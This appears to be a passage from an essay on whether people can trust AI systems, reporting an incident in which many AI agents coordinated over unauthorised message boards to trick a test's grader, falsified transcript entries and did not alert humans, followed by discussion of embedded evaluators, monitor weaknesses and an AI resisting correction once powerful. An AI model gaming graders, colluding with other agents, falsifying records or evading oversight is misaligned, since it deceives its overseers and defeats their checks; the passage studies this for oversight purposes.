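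Tests of finished products would have helped even less. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

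Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to work out why the agents had acted as they did. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

The agents' reasoning and messages suggested that their main motive was to learn how the test's automated grader worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Someone who saw only the attack might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the attack's peak. The AI found interest in the grader in 97 of them and judged this the main motive for about 60. It judged that another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts.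 METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

These motives call for different remedies. If agents want to steal answers, a company can guard the answers better. If they want to fool the grader, the company also needs to remove impossible tasks and protect the records that the grader reads. OpenAI could not have learned from a count of passed and failed tests which problem it had.

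METR's understanding was still incomplete. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the ones METR found were small trials and easy to spot. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. The copies made mistakes, sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and might have lied without anyone noticing. The hint tests also showed that a chain of thought can omit what led to a decision.

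The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent researchers to answer such questions after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

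### Can auditors judge what they cannot understand?

If people can't judge an AI directly, they may be able to trust the developers, auditors and regulators responsible for it. Durán and Pozzi attribute to Margit Sutrop the view that trust in AI is really trust in the people who design and develop it. Those people have motives and can bear responsibility, so they can be trusted in the full sense even if their software can't. But outsiders need a way to find out whether they deserve that trust.

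In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has begun giving this access to a team from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

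Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. So far, only METR is in the highest tier.

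On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

In October, METR reported that two outside evaluators, one from its own staff and one from Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. It had reported similar discoveries at Anthropic in March. Evaluators can find a weakness in a monitoring system by getting something past it, without fully understanding the models it monitors.

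Other questions are harder for an auditor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of agents' attempts to copy confidential files. An evaluator could stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitor catches, although she could stage only the kinds she had thought of. If the company claims that its newest model has no hidden aims, she has no comparable test. She could look for signs of hidden aims, but, as Nanda argued about deception, finding none wouldn't rule them out.

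Auditors can therefore judge much of what surrounds a model, including whether a company keeps complete records and follows its own rules. This matters because a company with an excellent model could still deploy it carelessly. But auditors have the same difficulty as everyone else in judging the model's aims, and better access helps only if they can interpret what they see.

Anthropic normally withholds some information from outside evaluators, including details of a model's design, partly because they may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share design details when the stakes justify it. Evaluators may need those details to judge what a chain of thought can reveal, since a model's design can affect how much it reasons without writing anything down.

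Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of experience with the process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says. Anthropic could answer this by admitting more evaluators, but bank examiners also know what a bad loan looks like, and nobody yet knows as well what a dangerous aim looks like inside a model.

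Bank examiners also have the advantage that banks can't refuse to let them in. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure is reassuring. But an evaluator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about offending the company.

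### When a record is enough

A track record can replace understanding when a system does similar tasks often and its mistakes can be undone. Software that counts cells on laboratory slides might handle thousands of slides a week, so its owners can quickly measure even a low error rate. The slides change little from week to week, and a technician can recount any that look wrong. The laboratory would gain little from also knowing how the software recognises a cell.

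The pancreas AI is an intermediate case because the operation is irreversible for the patient. Drugs can do irreversible harm too, but regulators can count the injuries and withdraw a drug that causes too many. Hospitals could similarly rely on the AI for a group of patients after a large trial on that group, as long as they kept checking the results and could stop using it. No such trial has yet been done on a group that includes the 34-year-old.

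A track record is least useful for judging actions that are rare, novel and irreversible. Suppose a company wants to let an AI train and release its own successor without human approval. Even if AIs had done this successfully three times, that record alone wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 63%. Thousands of successes on smaller tasks would add little evidence, because none of those tasks would have given the AI so much power, and an AI with bad aims might have good reason to behave well until it had that power. If the new system then resisted correction, the company might not be able to stop it and try again.
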